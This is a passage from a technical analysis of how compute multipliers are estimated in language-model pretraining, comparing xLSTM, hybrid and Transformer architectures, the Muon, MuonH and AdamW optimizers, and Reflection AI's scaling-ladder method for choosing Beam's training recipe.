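xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute level that Beck and colleagues tested. They show the gap on a chart without giving a figure for it, but their isoFLOP fits allow an estimate. When they plotted loss against model size, the compute-optimal models of both architectures fell close to a single line. A compute-optimal xLSTM and a compute-optimal Transformer of equal size therefore have about the same loss, and the ratio of their training budgets approximates xLSTM's compute multiplier.

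| Model size | Transformer (FLOPs) | xLSTM (FLOPs) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.2×10¹⁸ | 1.3×10¹⁸ | 2.4 |
| 400 million | 3.6×10¹⁹ | 1.7×10¹⁹ | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 1.8×10²⁰ | 9.0×10¹⁹ | 2.0 |
| 2 billion | 5.9×10²⁰ | 3.2×10²⁰ | 1.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.6×10²¹ | 4.0×10²¹ | 1.7 |
| 67 billion | 2.7×10²³ | 2.0×10²³ | 1.4 |

Only the rows from 400 million to 2 billion parameters lie within the range of the isoFLOP budgets. In those rows, xLSTM needs about half as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same loss. A compute multiplier of 2 corresponds to a loss only about 3 per cent lower at equal compute.

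xLSTM's advantage narrows as compute grows, with the multiplier falling by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. Beck and colleagues also fitted a power law to the grid results for each ratio of tokens to parameters, with loss proportional to C^(−η). The exponent η was between 0.047 and 0.050 for Transformers and between 0.046 and 0.047 for xLSTM, and it was higher for the Transformer at all five ratios where they report both. The multiplier calculated from these exponents also shrinks, by 5 to 13 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute.

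The gap narrows mostly because attention accounts for a smaller share of the Transformer's compute as models grow. The Transformer in each row uses more tokens than the xLSTM and more compute per token, and the multiplier is the product of these two ratios. At 100 million parameters, it uses 1.47 times as many tokens and 1.65 times as much compute per token. At 8 billion, the ratios are 1.33 and 1.24. The gap would probably narrow less if a developer lengthened the context as models grew.

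These estimates are rough, because they depend on locating the minimum of flat isoFLOP curves. A second set of fits, which used fewer budgets, gives multipliers at three context lengths:

| Model size | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The multiplier falls steeply at 8,192 tokens but hardly changes at the other two lengths. At 8 billion parameters, it is lower at 8,192 tokens than at 2,048, although attention uses a larger share of the Transformer's compute at the longer length. The fits are good evidence that xLSTM was ahead, but they do not establish how fast its lead shrinks.

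Optimizer tuning is another source of uncertainty. The exponent for the best Transformer size was 0.575, almost the same as Porian and colleagues found before they tuned the optimizer for each model size. That tuning lowered their exponent, and similar tuning could also change how xLSTM compares with the Transformer at larger budgets.

### Parallel and crossing frontiers

If the power laws for two architectures have the same exponent, their frontiers are parallel on logarithmic axes and the compute multiplier is constant. If the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with compute and the frontiers eventually cross. When a new design has a multiplier of m₀ at a budget of C₀, its multiplier at another budget C is

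m(C) = m₀ × (C/C₀)^(η_new/η_old − 1)

In this invented example, the old design has an exponent of 0.050, and each of four new designs has a multiplier of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| New design's exponent | Multiplier at 10²⁰ | Multiplier at 10²² | Multiplier at 10²⁴ | Frontiers cross at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | never |
| 0.049 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 10³⁵ |
| 0.047 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10²⁵ |
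| 0.045 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10²³ |

A test at 10²⁰ FLOPs would give the same result for all four designs. At 10²⁴, the first would halve the compute needed for training, while the last would raise it by a quarter. Distinguishing the designs requires tests at several budgets, which must be far apart because the results are noisy. With these exponents, the 0.35 per cent variation in loss that Dey and colleagues found between random seeds changes a multiplier by about 7 per cent.

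xLSTM's frontier could meet the Transformer's in the same way. Extending the main isoFLOP fits puts the crossing at around 10²⁶ FLOPs, while the second set of fits for the same context length puts it at around 2×10²⁴. Both are far beyond the data, so neither is a reliable forecast. Llama 3 405B took about 450 times as much compute as the largest run in the study. Even within the tested range, every model in the grid above about 7×10²¹ FLOPs was overtrained, since the largest size was 7 billion parameters. The top of the range therefore compares small models trained for a long time, rather than the best model of each kind for the budget.

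Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) had already warned in *Scale Efficiently* against extrapolating from small comparisons. They trained more than 200 Transformers with between 5 million and 30 billion parameters. They varied the depth, width and other dimensions of the small, base and large versions of Google's T5, then fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks. The same change had different effects at the three sizes, and the frontiers differed too. They concluded that searching for improvements at small scale "might not be an effective strategy" for large models.

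Tay and colleagues also found that a Transformer's shape had little effect on its pretraining loss but a large effect on its score after fine-tuning. In one of their examples, the model with the better pretraining result did worse after fine-tuning. Beck and colleagues measured only loss, so their study does not show whether xLSTM also dominates on benchmarks.

### A larger test in 2026

The largest controlled test of this kind used a hybrid of the two designs. Recurrent networks are poor at recalling exact details from long texts because their memory is limited, so hybrids keep some attention layers to help with recall. Several developers have adopted hybrids, and Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists versions of Qwen, Kimi, Granite and Nemotron.

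*Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, so the model is not a direct test of xLSTM. It has 7.0 billion parameters, close to the 6.8 billion of the institute's Olmo 3 7B, and was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens.

The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer. After allowing for the hybrid's slightly larger size, these savings correspond to compute multipliers of about 1.5 and 1.9. The institute also gave the hybrid an improved data mix, so the architecture may not account for the whole gain, though Merrill and colleagues say that an early trial with the old mix showed similar trends. On the other hand, the hybrid's learning rate was still about a third of its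 peak when it matched Olmo 3's final loss, so a shorter run planned to end there would probably have done better.

After mid-training, the hybrid led on all five groups of benchmarks. On four held-out tests, it was ahead by 6.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.7 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and behind by 0.1 points on the other two.

To isolate the architecture, Merrill and colleagues trained Transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models on identical data at seven sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each group, which gave these losses for compute-optimal models:

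| Compute (FLOPs) | Transformer | Hybrid | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.57 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.78 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10²² | 2.31 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10²³ | 2.15 | 2.12 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

The gap in loss shrinks from 0.11 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 0.04 at 10²², but the compute multiplier stays at roughly 1.7 because both curves are flattening. By 10²² FLOPs, the interval includes zero difference. When Merrill and colleagues checked the Transformer fit against the finished Olmo 3 32B, the fit's prediction was off by 1.7 per cent, about as much as the projected gap between the architectures.

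Merrill and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between the exponents. They then fixed the exponents at 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the other constants. The hybrid's constant for the data term was clearly lower than the Transformer's (83.7 against 94.9), so the hybrid needs fewer tokens to reduce that part of the loss by the same amount. But fixing the exponents assumes that the architectures improve at the same rate, so this fit cannot test whether they do.

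The two fits also give different predictions at larger scale. In the original fit, the hybrid has the lower irreducible loss (1.60 versus 1.65), so it stays ahead. With fixed exponents, its irreducible loss is higher (1.58 versus 1.55), and the frontiers would cross at very roughly 2×10²⁴ FLOPs. The small runs are therefore consistent with either outcome. The 7-billion-parameter run, at about 2.5×10²³ FLOPs, is better evidence that the advantage lasts at least to that scale.

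### FLOPs and hardware time

Equal FLOPs do not guarantee equal training time or cost. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) showed that the ranking of models can change with the measure of efficiency, such as parameters, FLOPs or speed. Speed is not a neutral measure either, because it depends on the chips and on how well programmers have optimised the software. *The Framework Tax* (2023) gives one reason why FLOPs and speed can differ, which is that a FLOP count does not include how much of the work a chip can do in parallel. This matters for recurrent models, which have to pass their memory from one chunk of text to the next in order.

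Beck and colleagues timed inference on a single Nvidia H100. When reading a prompt, the two architectures achieved a similar share of the chip's peak speed. With a prompt of 16,384 tokens, xLSTM produced its first token in 30 to 50 per cent less time than a Transformer of the same size. After that, the largest xLSTM generated each token faster than the smallest Transformer, which had to reload its stored record of the whole prompt at every step. They did not report a similar comparison for training, so their frontier shows that xLSTM needs fewer FLOPs, but not necessarily fewer chip-hours.

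Ai2 (2026) did check Olmo Hybrid's training speed. The first version kept all 32 of Olmo 3's heads, the parallel units within each layer. It had 7.7 billion parameters and trained about 4 per cent more slowly than Olmo 3. Removing two heads reduced the model to 7.0 billion parameters and made it train about 2.5 per cent faster than Olmo 3 in a rough test on 128 H100s. Ai2 therefore argues that the hybrid achieves its gain without slowing training. At equal speed, training on 35 per cent fewer tokens would also take about 35 per cent less chip time.

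Merrill and colleagues also place Olmo Hybrid on a compute frontier of open models. They draw the frontier through dense models only, because mixture-of-experts models can train at only about 50 to 80 per cent of a dense model's efficiency.

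## Muon and MuonH: an optimizer ranking that reverses as compute grows

The architecture studies used one optimizer throughout, but its tuning may have affected their results. When researchers compare optimizers, tuning can determine the result. In a 2026 comparison, the MuonH optimizer had the lowest loss at two middle compute budgets and the highest at the largest budget. Its learning rate was about right for the middle-sized models and much too high for the large ones.

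### What an optimizer does

After each batch of text, the training software calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer turns the gradient into an update to the parameters, scaled by the learning rate. If the rate is too low, the run ends before the model has learned all it could, and if it is too high, the parameters never settle.

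AdamW, the standard optimizer for most of the past decade, updates each parameter separately. It divides a running average of the parameter's gradient by a measure of that gradient's usual size, so that parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, write the averaged gradient as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds the gradient's strength in each. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction a strength of 1. If the strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1, a plain gradient step would move the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the third, while Muon would move them equally far in all three. Computing UVᵀ by exact factorisation is slow,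 so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW still updates the vocabulary tables and other parameters for which Muon is unsuitable.

Wen, Dang and colleagues introduced MuonH in December 2025. It fixes the size of each weight matrix and of each update:

W_new = R × normalise(W − ηR × normalise(u))

Here u is Muon's update, η is the learning rate, R is the matrix's initial size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and "normalise" scales a matrix to size 1. Each step therefore moves a matrix by a set fraction of its size, and weight decay is no longer needed. The developers reported a speedup of 20 to 30 per cent over weight decay and said that settings tuned on one model would work at other widths and depths.

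### The HyperP comparison

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (Ren and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, disputes the claim about depth. It proposes HyperP, a rule for carrying a learning rate tuned on a small model to larger ones:

η = η₀ × (T/T₀)^(−0.32) × (d/d₀)^(−0.5)

T is the number of training tokens, d is the number of layers, and the zeros mark the small model's values. The rule has no width term because fixing the size of the matrices already accounts for width.

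The token exponent comes from experiments in which Ren and colleagues trained a 208-million-parameter model on 10.4 billion to 166.4 billion tokens, and the best learning rate fell from 0.0152 to 0.0064. The depth exponent follows from how HyperP combines layers. In a model with d layers, it multiplies each layer's output by a factor proportional to 1/√d before adding it to the running total. One update at learning rate η then changes each layer's contribution by an amount proportional to η/√d. Over d layers, these changes can add up to an amount proportional to η√d, so η has to fall as 1/√d to keep the total change constant.

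They compared four methods:

- Muon, with its learning rate adjusted for depth and its weight decay adjusted for width
- plain MuonH, with the same learning rate at every size
- MuonH with HyperP
- MuonH with HyperP on a mixture-of-experts model.

The dense models had 208 million to 3.9 billion parameters and trained on the same text, at 50 tokens per parameter. For each method, the researchers tried six learning rates at the smallest size, kept the best and scaled up from there. They then fitted L = A·C^(−b) + C₀ to the five final losses. The table gives the dense results, with multipliers measured against Muon's fitted curve.

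| Compute (FLOPs) | Muon loss | Plain MuonH loss | MuonH + HyperP loss | Plain MuonH multiplier | MuonH + HyperP multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.14×10¹⁹ | 2.478 | 2.485 | 2.480 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1.49×10²⁰ | 2.226 | 2.210 | 2.219 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| 6.59×10²⁰ | 2.067 | 2.050 | 2.053 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 2.19×10²¹ | 1.959 | 1.956 | 1.931 | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| 5.96×10²¹ | 1.879 | 1.902 | 1.837 | 0.70 | 1.58 |

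At the largest budget, Muon would need 1.58 times the compute to match MuonH with HyperP, but only 0.70 times to match plain MuonH. The mixture-of-experts version reached a multiplier of up to 3.38 over the dense models, mostly because of its architecture.

The published multipliers do not exactly match those calculated from the measured losses. Reading the losses off a curve refitted to the Muon results gives multipliers of about 1.8 and 0.74 at the largest budget. Both sets of multipliers rank the methods in the same order.

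### What the smaller runs would have suggested

A comparison limited to the first three budgets would favor plain MuonH, with no apparent need for a scaling rule, even though plain MuonH ranks last at nine times the compute. It has the lowest loss at two of the three budgets, and MuonH with HyperP trails slightly at both.

Extrapolating from the three runs helps only partly. The table below shows two forecasts of the loss at 5.96×10²¹ FLOPs, one from a pure power-law fit and the other from a fit that adds the floor C₀.

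| Method | Power-law forecast | Forecast with a floor | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MuonH | 1.805 | 1.873 | 1.902 |
| MuonH + HyperP | 1.814 | 1.849 | 1.837 |
| Muon | 1.836 | 1.877 | 1.879 |

The power law ranks plain MuonH first. The curve with a floor correctly ranks HyperP first, because plain MuonH's losses were already starting to flatten, but it still ranks plain MuonH ahead of Muon. It also fits three constants to three points, so no points are left to test the fit.

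The floors fitted to all five budgets are also suspicious because they differ: 0.85 for MuonH with HyperP, 1.23 for Muon and 1.62 for plain MuonH. Irreducible loss should depend on the text and the tokenizer, which the three methods shared. A method whose learning rate gets steadily worse produces a curve that flattens early, which raises the fitted floor.

### How a fixed learning rate becomes a worse method

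In a finer sweep at the smallest size, MuonH's best learning rate was 0.0155. Scaling that value with the HyperP rule estimates the best rate at each larger size, for comparison with the 0.01 that plain MuonH used throughout.

| Parameters | Estimated best rate | Plain MuonH's rate, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 208 million | 0.0155 | 0.65 times |
| 570 million | 0.0092 | 1.1 times |
| 1.24 billion | 0.0062 | 1.6 times |
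| 2.31 billion | 0.0045 | 2.2 times |
| 3.9 billion | 0.0035 | 2.9 times |

Plain MuonH's learning rate was too low for the smallest models, but the best rate fell as the models grew and eventually dropped below it. Plain MuonH had its largest multiplier at 570 million parameters, where its rate happened to be nearly right. The HyperP runs used a rate about 1.3 times too high at every size, because the six rates in the first sweep included 0.01 and 0.02 but nothing between them. This error put them at a slight disadvantage at 570 million parameters, where plain MuonH was closer to the best rate, but it did not grow with model size.

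Two other effects made the error more harmful at scale. Using one fixed high rate raised the loss more in bigger models. With training held at 10.4 billion tokens and no depth correction, raising the rate from its best value to 0.020 added 0.023 to the loss of the smallest model and 0.098 to that of the 2.31-billion-parameter model. The same increase in loss also corresponded to a larger share of compute in the larger runs. On Muon's curve, 0.01 of loss is equivalent to about 7 per cent of compute at the smallest budget and 14 per cent at the largest.

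*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that Muon's best learning rate shifted noticeably with width in a set of small models, but the loss hardly changed because it was so insensitive to the learning rate. It warns that the effect on loss may become visible at larger widths.

### How much of the gain comes from MuonH

The multiplier of 1.58 compares two complete recipes, and only the MuonH recipe lowered the learning rate as the number of training tokens grew. Ren and colleagues note that earlier work on AdamW found the same exponent for this decrease, 0.32, and suggest that it may hold for any optimizer. If it holds for Muon, then Muon's learning rate was about two and a half times too high at the largest size, even if it was optimal at the smallest. Some of the 1.58 would then come from the baseline's poorly scaled learning rate.

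Muon and MuonH perform almost equally in the paper's best-tuned comparison. At 208 million parameters, after a joint sweep of Muon's learning rate and weight decay, Muon reached a loss of 2.479 and MuonH 2.475. The gap is equivalent to about 3 per cent of compute and is small enough to be seed noise. The evidence for HyperP as a scaling rule is therefore stronger than the evidence that MuonH makes better updates than Muon.

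Later work supports this. A normalisation step follows many of a language model's weight matrices, so doubling every entry in one of them barely changes the model's output. An update therefore affects the output mainly by turning the matrix, and how far it turns depends on the size of the update relative to the size of the matrix. Muon lets the matrices change size during training, so the same learning-rate schedule turns them by different amounts under Muon than under MuonH.

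*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded this effective step size during one optimizer's run and adjusted the other's learning rate to match it at every step. The results suggest that most of the difference between the two optimizers comes from step size and little from update direction. *HyperTransfer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced each optimizer's loss curve with the other, mainly by changing the learning-rate schedule. It also found that a schedule that nominally ends at 10 per cent of its peak rate effectively ends at about 4.7 per cent for Muon and 10 per cent for MuonH. In the HyperP comparison, the schedules for both optimizers nominally ended at 10 per cent.

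MuonH stayed ahead when Yuan and colleagues matched the effective endings, so the ending alone does not explain its advantage. But Muon could gain the same advantage from a schedule derived from MuonH's. MuonH may appeal to developers mainly because it has fewer settings to get wrong.

### Muon against AdamW: twofold, 1.4 or 1.1

Muon's advantage over AdamW is just as hard to measure. The Chinese company Moonshot made the best-known claim in February 2025. Liu, Su and colleagues, working there, trained five dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters on roughly 22 to 26 tokens per parameter. They searched a grid of settings for AdamW, then scaled Muon's updates to about the same size as AdamW's so that Muon could reuse the winning settings. With compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOPs), their fitted curves were

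Muon: L = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

They concluded that Muon needs about 52 per cent of AdamW's training FLOPs to reach the same loss, a multiplier of 1.9. However, AdamW's curve has the larger exponent, so the multiplier falls as compute grows. Taken literally, the curves give 2.2 at the smallest model's budget and 2.0 at the largest, a drop of about 8 per cent per tenfold increase in compute. Since the exponents are rounded to three decimal places, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent.

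Liu and colleagues also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.24 billion active parameters, and placed it on the frontier of MMLU score against training compute. The optimizer contributed little to that position. After 1.2 trillion tokens, partway through the training schedule, Moonlight scored 60.4 on MMLU and an identical model trained with AdamW scored 60.2. A DeepSeek model with the same architecture, trained with AdamW on slightly more tokens, scored 53.3. Moonshot's data is the most likely source of that gap. Muon made a bigger difference on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where Moonlight scored 37.2 and Moonshot's AdamW model scored 29.3.

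In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many claimed speedups came from weak baselines. They found that raising the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear twice as efficient as its baseline just because it used a better learning rate.

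"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" compares AdamW with ten other optimizers, each retuned one setting at a time until no change improved the loss by more than 0.003. The models had 130 million to 520 million parameters and trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla number of tokens. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. When the best settings were extrapolated to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, with eight times the Chinchilla tokens, AdamW averaged 67.2 on ten benchmarks and Muon 67.0. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

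This shrinking speedup could also come from tuning. Wen and colleagues treated four of AdamW's settings, including weight decay, as sensitive to scale, but only one of Muon's, the learning rate. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues' models, ranging from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They scaled each learning rate by a rule derived for that optimizer and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With this scaling, Muon's multiplier stayed near 1.4 at every size. When they instead scaled Muon by a rule that works well for AdamW, the multiplier fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters.

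*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the paper version of the MuonH proposal, similarly links the shrinking gains to the usual practice of holding weight decay constant. Some of its authors also worked on the 2025 benchmark.

| Study | How the researchers set Muon's tuning | Model sizes | Muon's multiplier over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reused AdamW's best settings | 399 million to 1.5 billion | about 1.9 |
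| Wen and colleagues | Retuned up to 520 million, then extrapolated | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 1.4 falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Tuned at 190 million, then scaled by rule | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 throughout |

The high estimate is harder to explain. Reusing AdamW's best settings should favour AdamW, unless the grid search missed them. Moonshot used a learning rate of 0.0009 at 545 million parameters, while the best rates in the 2025 benchmark were generally 0.004 to 0.008 at 520 million. The data and other parts of the set-up differed, so this gap is only weak evidence that a low learning rate slowed Moonshot's baseline.

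Batch size is another possible cause. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) argues that Muon keeps its data efficiency better than AdamW as batches grow. Moonshot used batches of about 0.8 million to 2.1 million tokens, while Qiu and colleagues used 0.12 million and therefore describe their own estimate as a lower bound. Wen and colleagues also cite small batches to explain why Muon did poorly in a rival benchmark.

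Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2 per cent change in loss could turn a multiplier of 1.4 into 1 or 2. The multipliers also exclude the time taken by Muon's own calculations, which can lengthen each step by up to 10 per cent. A 10 per cent increase would cancel nearly all of the gain from a multiplier of 1.1.

Developers have adopted Muon although there is no agreement on its compute multiplier over AdamW. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that used it for pretraining. This adoption suggests that Muon works at large scale, but the multiplier can't be measured without matching AdamW runs.

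### What a fair comparison needs

Each optimizer needs its own tuning, because identical settings can put one at a disadvantage. In the 2025 benchmark, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion. Each also needs its own rule for changing its settings with model size and token count, since a shared rule can favour the optimizer it was designed for.

The comparison should use finished runs, because Muon's loss falls faster than MuonH's early in training and MuonH overtakes it only near the end. The comparison should also cover more than one ratio of tokens to parameters, because Muon led the 2025 benchmark at the Chinchilla ratio, but two other matrix-based optimizers, SOAP and Kron, overtook it at eight times that ratio.

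Finally, researchers need to check the scaled settings on a large model. Qiu and colleagues halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay on their larger models, and neither change improved the loss. In the HyperP study, testing half and double the learning rate for all three dense methods at the largest size would have taken six more runs and more than doubled the compute for the comparison. The same test at 2.31 billion parameters would have increased that compute by about half, and would probably have exposed the problem with plain MuonH, whose learning rate was already about twice the best value.

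## Beam: choosing a training recipe from a ladder of small runs

The MuonH comparison showed that a ranking from small runs can fail to hold in larger ones. A developer preparing a large run faces this risk with every change it considers, from the optimizer to the filtering of web pages. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made these choices for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion total parameters and 23.4 billion active ones, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, dates the release of Beam's weights to 16 October 2026.

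### Building the ladder

A scaling ladder is a series of training runs of increasing size made with one recipe. Reflection AI's ladder has tiers from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, all smaller than the 23-billion target model. In any one experiment, all the tiers train on the same number of tokens per active parameter and have the same ratio of width to depth. To test a change, the team trains several tiers with it and compares their losses with the current recipe's.

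If every tier trains on r tokens per parameter, compute depends on size alone:

C = 6 × N × rN = 6rN²

Doubling the size therefore quadruples the compute. Beam trained on about 1,017 tokens per active parameter. A ladder with the same ratio would look like this:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Beam's compute, relative to this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 0.31 trillion | 5.5×10²⁰ | 6,100 times |
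| 0.5 billion | 0.51 trillion | 1.5×10²¹ | 2,200 times |
| 6 billion | 6.1 trillion | 2.2×10²³ | 15 times |
| 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ | 1 |

Fifteen runs at the 6-billion tier would take as much compute as Beam itself, so a developer can test most ideas only on the lower tiers.

Shorter runs use less compute but require extrapolating further to the final model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which Reflection AI cites for its method, describes testing most architecture changes at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter and training the main models at 500 to 1,000. At 200 tokens per parameter, a 6-billion-parameter tier would use 4.3×10²² FLOPs, and Beam would need 77 times as much. The ratio of tokens to parameters would also change, and that can alter a ranking, as it did in the optimizer benchmark.

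Each tier also needs its own learning rate, or the ladder could repeat plain MuonH's mistake. Reflection AI sets the peak rate with a rule:

peak learning rate ∝ N^(−α) × D^(−0.32) × B^0.5

B is the batch size. Weight decay changes with the square of the D and B terms. The exponent for tokens is the same as HyperP's. The team took the exponents for D and B from earlier work and fitted the dependence on N to sweeps at the lower tiers.

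Such rules are approximate. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar rule to models with up to 983 million parameters and tried it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The predicted learning rate differed from the best rate they tested by 37 per cent on average, partly because the tested rates were a factor of two apart.

### From a loss to a compute multiplier

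Reflection AI fits a curve to the losses of the current recipe, separately for each validation set:

L = aC^b + c

This has the same form as the Chinchilla frontier, a power of compute C plus a floor, here called c. The positive constant a sets the size of the part of the loss that compute can remove, and the negative exponent b sets how quickly that part shrinks.

Suppose a changed recipe reaches loss L with compute C. Solving the curve for compute gives the amount that the current recipe would need for the same loss, ((L − c)/a)^(1/b). Dividing by the compute actually used gives the multiplier, which the company calls compute efficiency:

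CE = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

An invented example shows how sensitive this number is. Suppose the current recipe has a loss of 0.60 bits per byte at some budget, with a floor of 0.30 and an exponent of −0.15, and a change lowers the loss by 0.01 at the same budget. The part above the floor falls from 0.30 to 0.29, and (0.29/0.30)^(1/−0.15) is 1.25. Reducing the loss by less than 2 per cent is therefore worth 25 per cent more compute. The table repeats the calculation with a different floor.

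| Floor c | L − c | Exponent b | Value of a 0.001 gain | Value of a 0.01 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 2% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 3% | 41% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.225 | 2% | 26% |

If the analyst sets the floor at 0.40 but keeps the exponent, the same gain appears to be worth 41 per cent. A real fit would usually adjust the exponent too, as in the last row, and most of the error would disappear. This is because the runs directly measure how steeply the loss falls as compute grows, and that slope is proportional to b × (L − c), which is the same in the first and last rows.

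Extrapolating the curve beyond the runs brings the error back. Over a further 15-fold increase in compute, the curve in the first row falls to 0.500 and the one in the last row to 0.509. A large model with a loss of 0.500 would have a multiplier of 1.0 against the first curve and about 1.5 against the other. The two curves have the same loss and slope at the smaller budget, so a developer with few tiers could have trouble telling them apart. The Chinchilla refits had the same uncertainty about exponents and floors. Multipliers measured within the ladder's range are therefore more reliable than those measured at the final model's scale.

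### The 5 per cent threshold

Two runs of one recipe with different random seeds end with slightly different losses, and a finite validation set adds sampling noise. Reflection AI found that a change had to move the multiplier by more than 5 per cent, up or down, to be distinguishable from this noise. On the first curve in the example, 5 per cent of compute corresponds to 0.0022 bits per byte, or 0.36 per cent of the loss.

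Repeated runs elsewhere suggest that this threshold is tight for very small models and generous for larger ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports runs of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each way of varying the seeds. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did, so either source alone was enough to produce most of the variation. When both vary, the difference in loss between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012. At the smallest budget in the HyperP study, a difference of that size was equivalent to about 8 per cent of compute.

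*What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) reports much smaller variation in longer runs. Across three runs of 1 trillion tokens each, validation loss differed by at most 0.04 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and 0.064 per cent for its Nemotron-H 8B. On the example curve, a 0.064 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a little under 1 per cent of compute. The paper cautions that three runs may understate the true range.

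This pattern may help explain why Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. Runs in the 300-million tier use little compute, but their results did not help the team much in choosing a training recipe.

Repeating a large run to measure its noise usually takes too much compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in score among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. This needs no extra training, though it measures something slightly different from the effect of a new seed.

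Testing at several tiers also helps filter out lucky results. If 5 per cent is two standard deviations of the noise, a worthless change would pass at one tier about once in 44 attempts, so a team that tried several hundred would accept a few. It would pass at two tiers only about once in 1,900 attempts, if the noise at each is independent. Reflection AI accepts a change only if it helps reliably across tiers and does not harm training stability or benchmark scores. Whether several tiers predict the final ranking better than one well-chosen size is a separate question.

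The threshold also screens out small improvements. Ten changes worth 2 per cent each would all fail the test, yet together they would be worth 22 per cent if their effects multiplied. The team periodically trained the next-largest tier with many proposals combined. If the result matched the projection, the combined recipe became the new baseline. These combined runs also exposed changes that worked alone but interfered with each other.

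### Making small runs repeat their data

Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens include only 13.7 trillion distinct ones. Training made an average of 1.5 passes over the English web text, 2.1 over the science and maths text and 2.3 over the code. A small tier needs far fewer tokens, so if it drew on the full collection, it would rarely repeat any text. Its results would then overstate the value of a small, excellent source that the final run has to repeat many times.

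Reflection AI avoids this by shrinking the collection along with the run, a method it calls data-limited subsampling. The 0.5-billion tier in the ladder above trains on one forty-seventh of Beam's tokens, so it would get one forty-seventh of each source. For code, that is about 78 billion of the 3.6 trillion distinct tokens. The small model would train on that code 2.3 times, as Beam did. Each tier also includes all the documents from the tier below, so moving up the ladder adds text without replacing any.

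Matching the number of passes doesn't guarantee that repetition does the same harm at each size. Lovelace and colleagues found that the penalty for repetition grows with model size, so results from a small tier may still underestimate it. Sampling also thins out near-copies that the filters missed. If a page has 47 near-copies in the full collection, the 0.5-billion tier would train on about one of them on each pass, and Beam would train on all of them.

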